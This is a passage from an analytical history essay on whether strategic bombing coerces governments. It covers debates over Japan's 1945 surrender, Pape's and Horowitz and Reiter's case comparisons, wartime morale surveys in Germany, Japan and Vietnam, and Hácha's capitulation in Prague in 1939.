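The Strategic Bombing Survey claimed that Japan would have surrendered in 1945 even without the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack. It based this claim on the testimony of Japanese leaders and on what it called a detailed investigation of all the facts. The historian Robert Newman, like Barton Bernstein, found that the testimony did not support the claim. Hasegawa goes further, arguing that the Survey's own evidence overwhelmingly points to the bombs and the Soviet attack as decisive. Frank doubts that the Survey's staff had time to investigate "all the facts". These criticisms make the Survey a poor authority for the claim that Japan would have surrendered in 1945, though they do not prove that it would have fought on into 1946.

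The Survey's claim does not support Pape either, although he also thinks the atomic bombs were unnecessary. He believes the prospect of invasion compelled Japan's leaders, but the Survey said they would have surrendered even if no invasion had been planned.

Frank found a better argument for an early surrender in the Survey's supporting volumes, which contain evidence on the railway bombing that the Americans ordered on 11 August. Japan was already desperately short of food, and about ten million people were on the edge of starvation when the war ended. Its cities relied on trains to bring food in, and the areas at greatest risk, from Tokyo to the south and west, held 48 per cent of the population. Frank expects that millions would have fled the cities almost at once, and that far more would have followed as famine spread. The upheaval would have started within about two weeks of the first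 attacks.

He believes that Hirohito would have stepped in to save the throne and that Japan would have surrendered between the end of August and the end of October. He suspects the Survey kept quiet about this because it wanted to improve the air force's reputation and would not boast of a victory won by starving millions of civilians. His explanation for the Survey's silence is a guess, but the railway plan is a serious reason to think Japan could have surrendered without either shock. The plan would also have combined punishment and denial, because the same attacks would have starved the cities and stopped the trains the army needed to move divisions to Kyushu.

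Frank admits the outcome was far from certain. Without the atomic bombs, Ketsu-Go might still have looked workable, and a longer argument in Tokyo would have given extremist officers more time to stop a surrender. He also thinks the overseas armies would have fought on until the Soviets intervened, so even this version of events depends partly on the Soviet attack.

He and Hasegawa disagree most about what would have happened without the Soviets.

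| What is missing | Hasegawa | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Both the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack | Rejects the Survey's claim but gives no date | Surrender between the end of August and the end of October |
| The atomic bombs | Surrender almost certainly before 1 November | Surrender between early September and early October |
| The Soviet attack | Two bombs would probably not have been enough | Surrender by the end of August or very early September |

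Bernstein also thought the Soviet attack would have been enough without the atomic bombs. He called a surrender before November "far more likely than not", but he assumed that heavy conventional bombing and the blockade would continue. Frank adds that without the atomic bombs the Soviets would have attacked ten days to two weeks later, after the railway raids had begun. Every account in this debate combines the Soviet attack with a siege of Japan from the air and the sea.

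The timing of the events makes it impossible to prove any of these estimates. For nearly three days after Hiroshima, Japan's leaders knew about an atomic bomb and were not yet at war with the Soviet Union. They spent those days waiting for Moscow to answer their request for mediation, so one bomb had not made them surrender by 9 August. We can't know whether they would have surrendered after another week, or if Moscow had refused to mediate but not attacked. The Soviet Union entered the war only after the first atomic bomb had fallen, so historians have to infer the effect of the Soviet attack alone from what people said, and many of those people named both events.

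### An earlier promise about the emperor

Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, had put the promise of a constitutional monarchy in his draft of the Potsdam Proclamation. Hasegawa argues that if Truman had left it in and asked Stalin to sign, Japan might have surrendered sooner, possibly before the Americans used the bomb. He does not think Japan would have accepted at once, because the army would still have demanded its other three conditions, and a constitutional monarchy was not what it meant by the *kokutai*. But Togo and his allies would have had better terms to defend, and they would have seen from Stalin's signature that Moscow might treat the emperor more harshly than Washington would.

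Stalin probably would not have helped. Frank concludes, drawing on *Racing the Enemy* itself, that Stalin would never have done anything to end the war before his armies could seize the territory his allies had promised him. The promise to Japan might also have encouraged it to hold out. Yonai reacted to the proclamation by saying that whoever speaks first is at a disadvantage and that there was no need to rush. Suzuki told a group of advisers that the enemy must now have its own reasons to end the war, and that "if we hold firm, they will yield before we do". Both were among the three council members who supported surrender on 9 August. If even they took the July terms as a sign of weakness, a further concession could have persuaded Hirohito to wait for a better one.

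The wording also worried a committee that advised the American chiefs of staff. It warned that some Japanese might read "the present dynasty" as a plan to depose or execute Hirohito and enthrone a relative, and that extremists might read the same sentence as a promise to preserve emperor worship. War Department planners proposed saying plainly that the Japanese could choose whether to keep their emperor as a constitutional monarch. The chiefs instead recommended leaving out any mention of the monarchy.

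Pape rules out softer terms as the cause of the surrender because Washington never promised to keep the emperor. He is right about the promise, but the American reply in August left room for hope. Stimson's diary suggests that Truman and Byrnes meant to give a guarantee about the throne in negotiations after an armistice. Hirohito accepted a reply that offered him less than Stimson's draft would have in July, so better terms cannot explain why he was willing to surrender in August. An explicit promise might still have shortened the argument in Tokyo over the reply.

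## How often have bombed governments given in?

One surrender cannot show how often bombing works, and Japan's is an especially poor guide because its few decision-makers faced so many pressures at once. Political scientists have therefore compared dozens of campaigns to see whether governments concede more often when their civilians are in danger or when their armies are.

### Pape's forty cases

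Pape set out to cover every attempt between 1917 and 1991 to coerce an opponent with strategic air power. He found 33, and counted 14 as successes and 19 as failures. He counted an attempt as a success if the target met the attacker's demands before its final defeat. Some of the targets, such as the Algerian and Afghan rebels, were not governments.

He left out disputes over minor matters. In 1934, for example, the British bombed Quteibi tribesmen in Aden to make their leaders pay a fine of 500 dollars and hand over men who had raided a caravan. He also left out cases where one side had a monopoly of force and cases where the threat was so vague that the target may not have understood it.

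Pape split any campaign in which the danger to the target changed partway through, which gave him 40 cases in total. He then rated each case on two scales.

| Rating | Danger to civilians | Danger of military failure |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Some risk, but no large part of the population has to change its daily life | Some risk, but leaders need no extra measures to stay confident |
| Medium | Large parts of the population must adapt, for example by evacuating | Control of the territory is in jeopardy, but measures such as further mobilisation can reduce the danger |
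| High | At least 1 per cent of the population may die despite the best precautions | Extra measures cannot assure success, but heavy losses might weaken the attacker's commitment |
| Very high | At least 5 per cent of the population is at risk | Loss of the territory is almost certain |

The military scale measures what leaders expected at the time. Pape rates Britain and France as militarily vulnerable in 1938 partly because Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, wrote privately that nothing they could do would save Czechoslovakia. Many military historians now think, however, that Germany would have lost a war that year.

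According to Pape's theory, a target gives in when its military vulnerability is high or very high, or when it faces a believable nuclear threat. This rule fits 37 of the 40 outcomes. Military vulnerability alone fits 35. Danger to civilians alone fits 24, the same number as guessing that every attempt will fail. Pape compared his result with tossing a coin, which is too easy a test when most attempts fail, but his rule also does far better than always guessing failure.

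In the next table, "high" includes very high, and "lower" covers every rating below high.

| Danger to civilians | Danger of military failure | Successes, all cases | Successes, conventional cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 6 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| High | Lower | 2 of 8 | 0 of 6 |
| Lower | High | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Lower | Lower | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Without the four nuclear cases, attackers succeeded one time in three, whether or not civilians were in great danger (4 of 12 cases when they were, and 8 of 24 when they were not).

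The best tests of punishment are the six conventional cases in which civilians were in great danger but the target's military plan still looked workable: Ethiopia in 1936, China from 1937 to 1945, Britain in September 1940, Germany from 1942 to 1944, Japan before August 1945 and the Afghan rebels of the 1980s. None of the targets gave in. Italian aircraft used poison gas in Ethiopia at least eighteen times, and about 225,000 Ethiopians died in the war, roughly 2 per cent of the population. Japanese air raids on Chinese cities caused 266,000 civilian casualties between April 1938 and December 1941.

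Japan in August 1945 is a separate case. Pape rates it very high on both scales and lists it as a nuclear success. It therefore fits either explanation, so the comparison cannot settle why Tokyo surrendered.

The theory failed in three cases: the Spanish Republic in 1939, Britain and France over Poland in 1939, and Germany in 1945. In each, the target held out when the theory predicted it would concede. The Spanish Republicans feared reprisals from the victors, so surrender may have looked as bad to them as defeat.

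### Horowitz and Reiter's 53 attempts

In *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, the political scientists Horowitz and Reiter (2001) examined attempts to coerce through air power from 1917 to 1999. They tested whether such attempts are more likely to work if they exploit military rather than civilian vulnerability, whether the target's form of government affects the chances of success, and whether success is less likely if the attacker demands a change of leadership. They used a probit model, which estimates how much each factor changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome when the others stay the same.

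They found that coercion was more likely to work when the target's military vulnerability was higher, and that greater civilian vulnerability made no difference. This agrees with Pape but doesn't independently confirm his findings, because the two studies cover mostly the same wars.

Horowitz and Reiter found that the form of government made no difference either. If Trenchard was right about the force of public opinion, bombing should work best where voters can remove their leaders. The result does not support this idea, but it covers every kind of air coercion, so it does not directly test the effect of bombing voters.

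Attackers who demanded a change of leadership succeeded less often. Leaders who would lose power by conceding have less reason to concede, much as Japan's leaders resisted terms that threatened the emperor. But attackers probably make this demand most often in their bitterest wars, which would be hard to settle anyway, so the demand may explain only part of the difference.

The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?*, a blog post about possible American strikes on Syria, quotes Horowitz and Reiter's overall count of 53 cases, with 19 successes (36 per cent) and 34 failures. Horowitz and Reiter counted a success when the target obeyed a threat before any attack, as well as when it yielded shortly after one, so some successes involved no bombing. They also included air power aimed at armies and supply lines, and found that success was associated with military vulnerability. The 36 per cent figure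 is therefore not the success rate for bombing cities.

Pape warns that air power alone may not account for the outcomes in his table, because many attackers also used armies or navies. The 36 per cent is the share of attempts in which a government gave in, for whatever reason, while an enemy was using or threatening air attack. The rate is probably lower for attacks on cities alone, and no government gave in during Pape's six conventional cases of heavy punishment without high military vulnerability.

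### Which attempts get counted

If a government gives in as soon as an enemy threatens its cities, there is no campaign to study. Lists of campaigns therefore make threats against civilians look less effective than they are. Pape reduced this problem by including four disputes in which the attacker only made threats: Germany against Britain and France in 1938 and in 1939, the Soviet Union against Britain and France over Suez in 1956, and the United States against the Soviet Union over missiles in Cuba in 1962. The targets gave way in three of the four, compared with 13 of the other 36 cases.

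That is a much better record for threats, but it does not show that fear of conventional bombing was enough. Suez and Cuba involved nuclear weapons. In 1938 British leaders feared for their cities, since an official study had predicted 600,000 deaths in the first sixty days of an air war, but they also thought Czechoslovakia was indefensible.

Pape concedes that leaving out vague threats may have the opposite effect, exaggerating how well gradual threats to civilians work, because targets often did not believe vague threats.

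Counting threats instead of campaigns would avoid some of these difficulties. The political scientist Todd Sechser designed the *Militarized Compellent Threats* dataset to study when such threats work, but it covers more than air power, so it can't give a success rate for threats to bomb cities.

Another bias arises because attackers choose the wars in which they hurt civilians. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, the political scientist Alexander Downes argues that states are more likely to do this when a war starts going worse for them. He includes sieges and blockades as well as bombing, and his data cover all interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2003, according to a review published by the Carnegie Council. He had already argued in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* that states in long wars of attrition become desperate to win and to save their own soldiers' lives. He finds democracies especially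 likely to target civilians in these circumstances. In the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, they quickly beat much weaker opponents and so had no need to target civilians deliberately.

The record of attacks on civilians therefore leaves out easy wars and over-represents stubborn opponents. Similarly, a drug that doctors give only to dying patients will have a poor record even if it helps some of them. This bias makes punishment look weaker than it would be against an average opponent. It also explains why attackers keep trying a method that usually fails. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes calls attacking civilians a calculated risk rather than an irrational gamble, even though it does not always work.

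Pape replies to the argument about hard cases that military coercion deals with hard cases by its nature, because the target usually values its territory more than the attacker does. If so, the record is a fair guide for a government deciding whether to bomb another country into giving up something important. He also says there are almost no cases in which coercion would probably have worked but nobody tried it. That is hard to verify, because a threat that nobody made leaves even less evidence than one that succeeded at once.

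The choice of attackers may partly offset the choice of targets. Pape argues that states rarely attempt coercion unless they are strong enough to protect themselves from retaliation, and that a conventional air campaign usually requires control of the air. The attackers on his list are therefore stronger than average, which should raise their success rate.

Some attackers wanted to annex land and remove the people living on it, which is Downes's other explanation for attacks on civilians. They were not trying to coerce anyone, so counting their campaigns as failed coercion makes punishment look less effective than it is, while counting the captured land as a concession makes it look more effective.

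To correct for these choices, a researcher has to explain both why states bomb and what happens afterwards. *Understanding the impact of air power* (2019) introduced a dataset on interstate wars from 1914 to 2003 for studying both. Its cases are more complete and easier to compare than those in earlier collections, but they still cannot show what would have happened if the attackers had spared the cities.

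### Mixed campaigns and few cases

In many campaigns the attacker threatened a country's people and its army at the same time. Pape's four conventional successes with great danger to civilians were against Britain and France in 1938, Poland in 1939, the Netherlands in 1940 and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in 1982. All four targets were also highly vulnerable militarily. Both punishment and denial contributed, so crediting the air raids alone would attribute to punishment some of what the army achieved.

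Venable and Lukasik (2021), in *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25*, report that the political scientists Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman used the 1999 air war over Kosovo as a further case and suggested that Pape had not given strategic bombing credit for reinforcing other pressures. Bombing that would achieve nothing alone might still help persuade a government that was already losing to give in.

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Pape (2022) says he aims to explain whether military pressure made the target accept the demands and, if so, how much strategic air power contributed compared with ground or naval forces. His detailed case studies can do this, but the forty-case comparison can't because it gives each case only two ratings and an outcome. The comparison does offer some evidence against the idea that punishing civilians adds greatly to the effect of military pressure. Among conventional cases with high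 military vulnerability, attackers succeeded in 4 of 6 when civilians were also in great danger and in 8 of 9 when they were not. If punishment had added much, the first success rate should have been higher.

But six cases are a very small sample. If heavy punishment worked one time in four, six failures in a row would happen about 18 per cent of the time (0.75 to the sixth power). If it worked half the time, the chance would be below 2 per cent. The six failures are strong evidence against Douhet's promise of a reliable weapon, but weak evidence against the claim that punishment occasionally works. These figures also assume that the cases are independent, but three come from the same world war.

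Horowitz and Reiter's result also rests on only 53 cases. With so few, estimates have a wide margin of error in both directions, and a statistical model can easily miss a modest effect. Their failure to find an effect of civilian vulnerability therefore does not prove that there is none.

### Who decides what counts?

Pape has to judge what leaders expected, sometimes from very little evidence. He found no record of how Emperor Haile Selassie rated Ethiopia's military prospects, so he relied on a foreign-affairs adviser who believed, a few weeks before the last Italian offensives, that the coming rains would favour the Ethiopians. Pape already knew that Ethiopia had not surrendered, and he risked choosing the rating that fitted that outcome, which would favour his own theory.

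In his forty-case comparison, Pape rates Japan's military vulnerability as only medium until August 1945, but in his chapter on Japan he already rates it as high in June. Japan's Ketsu-Go plan, which was meant to wear down American resolve, fits his definition of high vulnerability almost exactly. If he had used that rating and treated June and July as a separate case, his theory would have predicted a surrender that did not happen.

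One such change would not overturn his result. Pape expected disputes over individual cases and calculated that his theory would have to fail in more than ten others before chance could explain its record. That is a good answer to isolated mistakes, but it does not help if he leaned the same way in many doubtful cases. Nor does it help if high military vulnerability means little more than losing a war, since governments that are losing can be expected to make concessions. Pape would have to reply that his targets could still fight on, and that in three cases they did.

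Pape's rule for success is also open to question. Venable and Lukasik, historians who teach at the US Air Force's Air Command and Staff College, object that he counts the bombing of Germany in 1945 as a failure because Allied armies had to fight all the way to Berlin, even if bombing made their advance much easier. Pape answers that coercion is supposed to spare the attacker that fight. His strict rule lowers the success rate for every kind of bombing. But counting Germany as a success would help his theory, because he had predicted that Germany would give in, given its high military vulnerability.

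Mendes (2019), in *Air Power Meets Clausewitz*, questions the premise behind this rule, that coercion is fundamentally different from war. Pape admits that denial and ordinary fighting overlap, since both confront a government with military failure. He thinks the overlap doesn't matter as long as one can tell a concession from a complete military defeat.

Venable and Lukasik also describe two earlier criticisms of the book. John Warden, a retired US Air Force colonel, complained in 1997 that Pape undervalued strikes on leaders and focused too much on armies, although many conflicts are about more than territory. If Warden is right, a list of mostly territorial wars may exaggerate the importance of denial. Pape says he chose disputes over important interests because a target may give up something trivial under almost no pressure.

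Barry Watts, another critic, thought Pape's account of war was too tidy and left out chance, uncertainty and friction. Pape had conceded in the book that domestic politics, organisations and psychology can also affect outcomes, but he set them aside to isolate the military causes. Omitting these factors makes the pattern look more certain than it is, but does not obviously favour either punishment or denial.

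Venable and Lukasik want the US Air Force to think more about strategic attack, and they blame Pape for discouraging it. But they agree with him that bombing civilians to turn them against their leaders is unlikely to work. They want air forces to attack an enemy's logistics, its transport and the sources of its rulers' power, and to support armies and navies rather than replace them.

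## Why does suffering under bombing seldom turn into surrender?

All the targets in Pape's six clearest cases of punishment suffered terribly, but none gave in. His comparison does not show what happened between the bombing and the decision to fight on. For punishment to work, bombing has to lower people's morale, low morale has to turn into opposition to the government, and that opposition has to make leaders concede. American researchers who interviewed German and Japanese civilians about the raids soon after the fighting stopped found that bombing did lower morale, but that few people then turned against their government in any way that threatened it.

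### From bombs to low morale

The most detailed evidence comes from the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947). In June and July 1945, interviewers spoke to 3,711 civilians in 34 towns and cities in the American, British and French zones of occupation. Some of these places had not been bombed, while others had received almost 50,000 tons of bombs.

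The interviewers used two sets of questions. One dealt directly with air raids, and only people who had lived through them answered it. The other began with the war in general and left bombing until near the end, so researchers could compare bombed and unbombed towns without prompting anyone to blame the raids. People said whether they had ever reached a point where they did not want to go on with the war, what they had thought of unconditional surrender at the time, and whether they had believed their leaders wanted what was best for them. The researchers also combined dozens of answers into an index of morale.

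Ninety-one per cent of respondents said bombing had been the hardest part of the war for civilians, and even in unbombed towns 88 per cent said so. But morale did not keep falling as the weight of bombs increased.

| Bombing of the town | Average tons dropped | High morale | Willing to surrender unconditionally | Believed leaders wanted what was best for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56% | 51% | 62% |
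| Light | 500 | 51% | 54% | 52% |
| Medium | 6,000 | 42% | 59% | 44% |
| Heavy | 30,000 | 44% | 59% | 48% |

In Germany, the first 6,000 tons of bombs were associated with a drop of 14 percentage points in the share of people with high morale. Another 24,000 tons were associated with no further drop and with slightly higher trust in leaders. *The Age of the World Wars, 1914–1945*, an economic analysis of the bombing, describes this as diminishing and even negative returns. It also points out that 40 to 50 per cent of Germans were demoralised without any bombing of their own town.

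One reason for the levelling off is that extra bombs on a ruined city harmed fewer new people. In towns with medium bombing, 67 per cent of people had suffered serious personal harm, such as an injury, a death in the family, or damage to their home together with lost sleep or poor health, compared with 72 per cent in heavily bombed towns. Morale fell much more steadily with personal loss than with the weight of bombing. The share of people with high morale fell from 59 per cent among those who had suffered none of these things to 35 per cent among those who had suffered most. The Survey also suspected that many of the most demoralised people had left the worst-hit cities before the interviewers arrived, which would make morale there look better than it had been.

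The comparison between towns has other weaknesses. People in unbombed towns heard about the raids from evacuees and expected to be next, so the table understates the total effect of bombing. But the heaviest bombing fell on large cities, where opposition to the Nazis was already stronger, and this exaggerates the difference. Germans who had just lost the war also had good reason to tell an occupying power that they had given up on Hitler early.

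Political belief affected people's willingness to surrender more than bombing did. In heavily bombed towns, 20 per cent of committed Nazis said they had been willing to surrender, compared with 65 per cent of non-Nazis. Terrified people were no more willing to surrender than calm ones, which counts against theories that rely on terror. Of 36 comparisons between people's emotional reactions to raids and other measures of their morale, only three showed a relationship.

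The findings from Japan are similar but less precise. In the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947), civilians named air attack as the most important reason for doubting victory and for not wanting to continue the war. People who had been through raids had only slightly lower morale than people who had not, because bombing, shortages and military defeats had lowered morale across the country. The sample also implied that bombing had killed about 900,000 people, nearly three times the 330,000 that the Survey derived from official Japanese sources. An interview study that overestimated deaths by so much may also be unreliable on other matters.

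The Survey concluded from the German figures that the Allies could have damaged morale more by spreading the same bombs over as many towns as possible. This would probably have made more Germans miserable, but it would have brought surrender closer only if their misery had put pressure on the government.

### From low morale to opposition

After the war, three-quarters of Germans said that by the beginning of 1944 they had thought it was lost, yet Germany fought on for another 16 months. In Japan, people became more critical of their leaders and lost confidence in one another, but the Survey found that they were too busy trying to solve their own urgent problems to organise a revolt.

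Many people escaped the bombing by leaving their cities. The first American raid on Sofia in November 1943 caused only about 150 casualties, but *The Bombers and the Bombed* (Overy 2014) reports that thousands fled the city. Almost five million Germans moved to other areas during the war. The Survey estimated that more than 8.5 million Japanese, about a quarter of the urban population, left their cities, while *The Impact of Urban Evacuation in Japan during World War II* (Plung 2023) puts the number at more than ten million. About a third of the evacuees were war workers, most of whom left without waiting for their workplaces to move.

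Fleeing was a sensible response to bombing, and it did not require anyone to confront the police. It also scattered the people most likely to be discontented, since Japanese with the weakest morale were the most likely to leave. Evacuees spread bad news and strained food supplies in the places that took them in, but families looking for housing in the countryside were poorly placed to start a political movement.

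People who stayed often missed work. Germans in unbombed towns reported an average of 17 days off in 1944, and those in heavily bombed towns 24. In Japan, about two workers in five admitted missing more than 14 days during the war months of 1945. The reasons Japanese workers gave suggest hardship more than protest. The most common was sickness, followed by the need to provide for their families and then by problems such as wrecked factories and disrupted transport. Apart from the most committed workers, who were absent least, the Survey found no clear relation between morale and absence. Absence reduced factory output, but it was not a demand that the government make peace. Ash argues in *Terror Targeting* that much worse living conditions did not make Germans or Japanese stop working.

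Bombing also made people depend more on the state. A family that had lost its home needed shelter, new ration papers and money to replace its belongings, and in wartime the authorities controlled most of these. In Germany the government paid compensation for bomb damage and organised evacuation, which the Survey thought had prevented an even greater fall in morale. Parents who sent their children away resented having to leave much of their upbringing to the Nazi party, but if they opposed it openly they could lose the help they needed.

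Exhaustion had a similar effect. A German morale report from Lüneburg in August 1944 described people who saw no point in worrying and left everything to the leadership. Opponents of the regime in Hanover later said the raids had made their work harder, because people were busy keeping their families alive and had no energy to prepare a revolution. In heavily bombed towns, 12 per cent of those interviewed mentioned apathy or fatigue without being asked specifically about either. The Survey thought such people were easier for a police state to control, although it admitted it had too few measures of apathy to be sure.

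Some of the resentment was directed at other victims. In January 1943, the security police in Krefeld, a Rhineland town that the British had bombed early in the war, reported widespread satisfaction that Berlin had finally been hit. People complained that the government had retaliated against England at once after one light raid on the capital, but had found no aircraft to avenge Cologne or Düsseldorf. They were angry with both the government and Berliners, who might otherwise have been their allies against it.

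Anyone who opposed the Nazi regime took an enormous risk. The Gestapo, the secret state police, arrested about one German adult in every 1,200 for a political or religious offence in 1944. German courts passed 5,336 death sentences in 1943, nearly six times as many as in 1940, and about a third of them were for treason. These totals include foreign workers. The Gestapo also relied on many unpaid informers, and people knew that it might punish the relatives of anyone it caught. Bombing did some damage to this system by destroying records and driving police offices out of Berlin. A few detectives warned people that they were about to be arrested and then listed them as missing. But the system kept working almost to the end.

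Repression cannot be the whole explanation, because bombed democracies did not revolt either. The British scientist Solly Zuckerman found that German raids on Hull and Birmingham in 1941 had caused no panic and no loss of health or productivity, according to *The Age of the World Wars, 1914–1945*. Ash, a US Air Force officer, writes that civilian morale was about equally strong in dictatorships and democracies, probably because both kept a sense of common purpose. Fear of defeat is a more definite cause than common purpose, and the interviews support it. Japanese civilians drew strength from their fear of what defeat would bring. German propaganda told people that they were all in the same leaky boat and had to row whether or not they liked the other passengers. An attacker who gives no believable assurance about what will follow surrender strengthens that argument.

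Anger at the attacker seems to have mattered less than people often suppose. About a third of Germans said they had blamed the Allies for the raids, and about half said they had not, many of them because Germany had done the same to others. Blame did not rise consistently with the weight of bombs, except among Nazis. The Japanese blamed their own leaders more often than the Americans, and fewer than a fifth of people in and around Hiroshima and Nagasaki expressed hatred of the Americans for using the atomic bombs. But the interviewers were Americans, in countries that Allied troops had just occupied, so many respondents may have hidden their anger. Wartime polling in Ukraine does not have this problem. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence that anger did not grow with each extra raid than that there was little anger.

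### More resistance where more bombs fell

*Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*, a 2021 paper by the economists Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Hans-Joachim Voth, is a serious challenge to the evidence that bombed populations stayed passive. It compares records of treason trials with the bombing of more than 900 German towns and cities. Because the Allies did not choose their targets at random, the economists used differences in the weather, which affected where bombers could attack but should not otherwise have affected people's politics. Places bombed more heavily because of the weather had noticeably more resistance to the regime. Exposure to BBC radio also increased resistance, especially in combination with bombing.

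This fits some of the Survey's own evidence. Its informants in opposition groups agreed that raids disrupted their work but made people more receptive to their message. In unbombed towns, 27 per cent of people admitted they had started listening to Allied broadcasts during the war, compared with 35 to 38 per cent in bombed towns. Bombing could therefore exhaust most people in a city and still push a few into resistance.

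The trials are an imperfect measure of resistance because they include only people the police caught. If the Gestapo watched bombed towns more closely, trials would rise there even if resistance did not, and using the weather does not remove this problem. But the study is better than the interviews at separating the effect of bombing from the politics of the cities the Allies chose to bomb. It is good evidence that bombing produced some opposition, so Douhet was partly right, but he overestimated the scale. The resistance that the courts punished came from individuals and small groups, who never came close to forcing the government to make peace.

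### Bombed hamlets in Vietnam

Two studies of the Vietnam War examine the same step with much more detailed data. The United States bombed many hamlets in South Vietnam, the country it was defending, to try to defeat the communist insurgents, the Viet Cong. American and South Vietnamese officials regularly graded the security of thousands of hamlets, so researchers can see whether bombing moved a hamlet towards the government or towards the insurgents.

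Aircraft were more likely to bomb hamlets where the Viet Cong were already strong, so if the Viet Cong still controlled those hamlets a few months later, the bombs might have had nothing to do with it. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), the political scientists Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas examined bombing in September 1969 and control of the same hamlets that December, taking account of who had controlled each one beforehand. They also matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones, and tried other statistical methods in case the matching had missed something. With each approach, they found that bombing shifted control towards the Viet Cong.

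Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin found a better comparison in their 2018 paper *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*. A computer program combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score, then rounded the score to one of five grades. Military planners used the grade in deciding where to bomb. Two hamlets with scores of, say, 2.49 and 2.51 were practically identical, but rounding put them in different grades, and the one with the worse grade was more likely to be bombed. Dell and Querubin worked out the original scores and compared hamlets just above and below the rounding thresholds.

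They estimate that going from no air strikes to the average amount of bombing raised the probability that a hamlet had an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, when only 38 per cent of hamlets in the sample had one. The probability that the Viet Cong's political organisation was active rose by 25 points. Bombing also weakened local government and made people less likely to take part in non-communist civic groups. The method works only for hamlets near a threshold, so it cannot show what bombing did in places that one side held securely. But chance alone decided which side of the threshold those hamlets fell on, so the study is stronger evidence than any comparison of bombed and unbombed German cities.

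Both studies contradict the idea that bombing people makes them abandon the side the attacker is fighting, but they are only indirect evidence about surrender. Villagers in a civil war can help either of two rival authorities, and both may have armed men nearby, whereas a German in Hamburg had no other government to turn to. The bombs in South Vietnam came from the villagers' own government and its ally, so they could also drive people to the Viet Cong by showing that Saigon would not protect them. Control of a hamlet also depends partly on who can patrol it at night, whatever its people want. Only leaders in Hanoi could accept American demands, and neither study measured how bombing affected their decisions.

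### From opposition to concession

Even if bombed people turn against the war, their leaders will surrender only if they care more about this opposition than about what they would lose by giving in. The Nazi leaders knew that morale was poor because their security service sent them frank reports. One from the Munich region in March 1944 recorded the view that someone "ought to make an end" of the war. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS and the police, had said in 1937 that the home front would be a theatre of war alongside land, sea and air. When opposition appeared there, the regime treated it as an enemy and arrested and executed more people.

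Surrender would have been worse for the Nazi leaders than for most Germans. An ordinary family could hope that it would bring peace and a fairly normal life, but in 1943 the Allies had promised to punish the leading war criminals. Suppose a dictator expects to lose power and probably his life if he surrenders, and thinks he has one chance in ten of surviving if he fights on. Another 50,000 civilian deaths would hardly change his choice, unless he cared about the victims or their deaths made his own fall more likely. Hitler never surrendered. He killed himself when Soviet troops were already in Berlin, and the German forces surrendered about a week later.

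The political scientist Hein Goemans made a more general version of this argument in his 2000 book *War and Punishment*, based mainly on the First World War. He argued that leaders who repress part of their population, but are not secure enough to survive a defeat, risk exile, prison or death even if they lose on moderate terms. They have little to gain from settling early, so they may keep fighting in the hope that a victory will save them. This fits Horowitz and Reiter's finding about attackers who demanded a change of leadership.

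The leaders who could end the war are also better protected from the bombs than most civilians. In another report from Munich in 1944, people recalled a patriotic line about Germany living on even if its people had to die, and asked whether the survivors would be "the people in the bomb-proof shelters". An attacker can try to make leaders share the danger by targeting them directly, a strategy called decapitation.

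Elected leaders have to answer to bombed voters, but often not until the war is over. Britain's parties, for example, put off the general election until 1945. Voters who fear occupation may also punish a government more severely for surrendering than for letting the bombing continue, so a wartime election might not help the attacker.

Public suffering is most likely to move leaders when they fear they will lose power if they fight on and believe they can keep something important if they stop. Yonai and Kido, who feared unrest but hoped to save the throne, were in roughly this position in August 1945. Hitler was not, and an attempt to remove him failed. Army officers tried to kill him with a bomb in July 1944, but he survived, most of the army stayed loyal, and the regime executed the leading plotters.

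## When have attacks on cities been followed by concessions?

Some leaders have given in while an enemy was bombing or threatening their cities, though Hitler never did despite the bombing of German cities. The best evidence that punishment works comes from Prague in 1939, Rotterdam in 1940, Hanoi in 1972, Tehran in 1988 and Belgrade in 1999, but in every case the leaders were also under some other pressure. How much the attack or threat achieved therefore depends on what the attacker demanded, what other pressure the leaders already faced, and how much they conceded.

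### Prague, March 1939

Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia, reached Berlin shortly before midnight on 14 March 1939. Hitler received him after 1 a.m. and demanded that he accept German rule over Bohemia and Moravia, the Czech part of the country, and keep his army from resisting. Hácha signed before 4 a.m. German troops entered Prague on 15 March without any bombing.

His state was already breaking up. The Munich agreement had handed its border regions to Germany the previous autumn, and Slovakia had declared independence a few hours before he left. *Smutné výročí* (1999), an article in a Czech military review, counts only about 117,000 conscripts in the army, some cut off in the east. German motorised units could reach some of the army's barracks in less than an hour. The article concludes that armed resistance could only have been symbolic.

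Hermann's *Die Desintegration des tschechoslowakischen Staates* (2011) uses the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, to show that on 10 March Hitler had already chosen a date for the invasion. Hácha could not stop it and could affect only how the Germans came in. According to Hewel's *Record of a meeting between Hitler and Czech president Hacha* (1939), the minutes of a German diplomat, Hitler promised the Czechs autonomy if they let his troops in peacefully and said he would otherwise crush them by force. Hácha replied that resistance would be foolish, and asked how he was supposed to hold back a whole nation within four hours.

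The role of the threat to bomb Prague is less clear. The minutes do not mention it, but they also omit what German officials said to Hácha between his two sessions with Hitler. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, threatened to destroy Prague completely from the air and that Hácha then signed, according to a passage reproduced on the history website PHDN. Radio Prague International's *March 15, 1939* reports that Hácha at first refused to sign and collapsed after hearing the threat.

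Göring gave a different account in May 1939, when the British ambassador, Henderson, challenged him about the threat (Henderson's letter, *British Blue Book*, 1939). He did not deny making it, but he claimed that Hácha had been willing to sign from the start, and that the government in Prague had agreed by telephone and had then warned that at least one battalion might open fire. Göring said he told Hácha only then that he would bomb Prague if any Germans died. The Czech article contradicts him, because it says Hácha could contact Prague only after signing.

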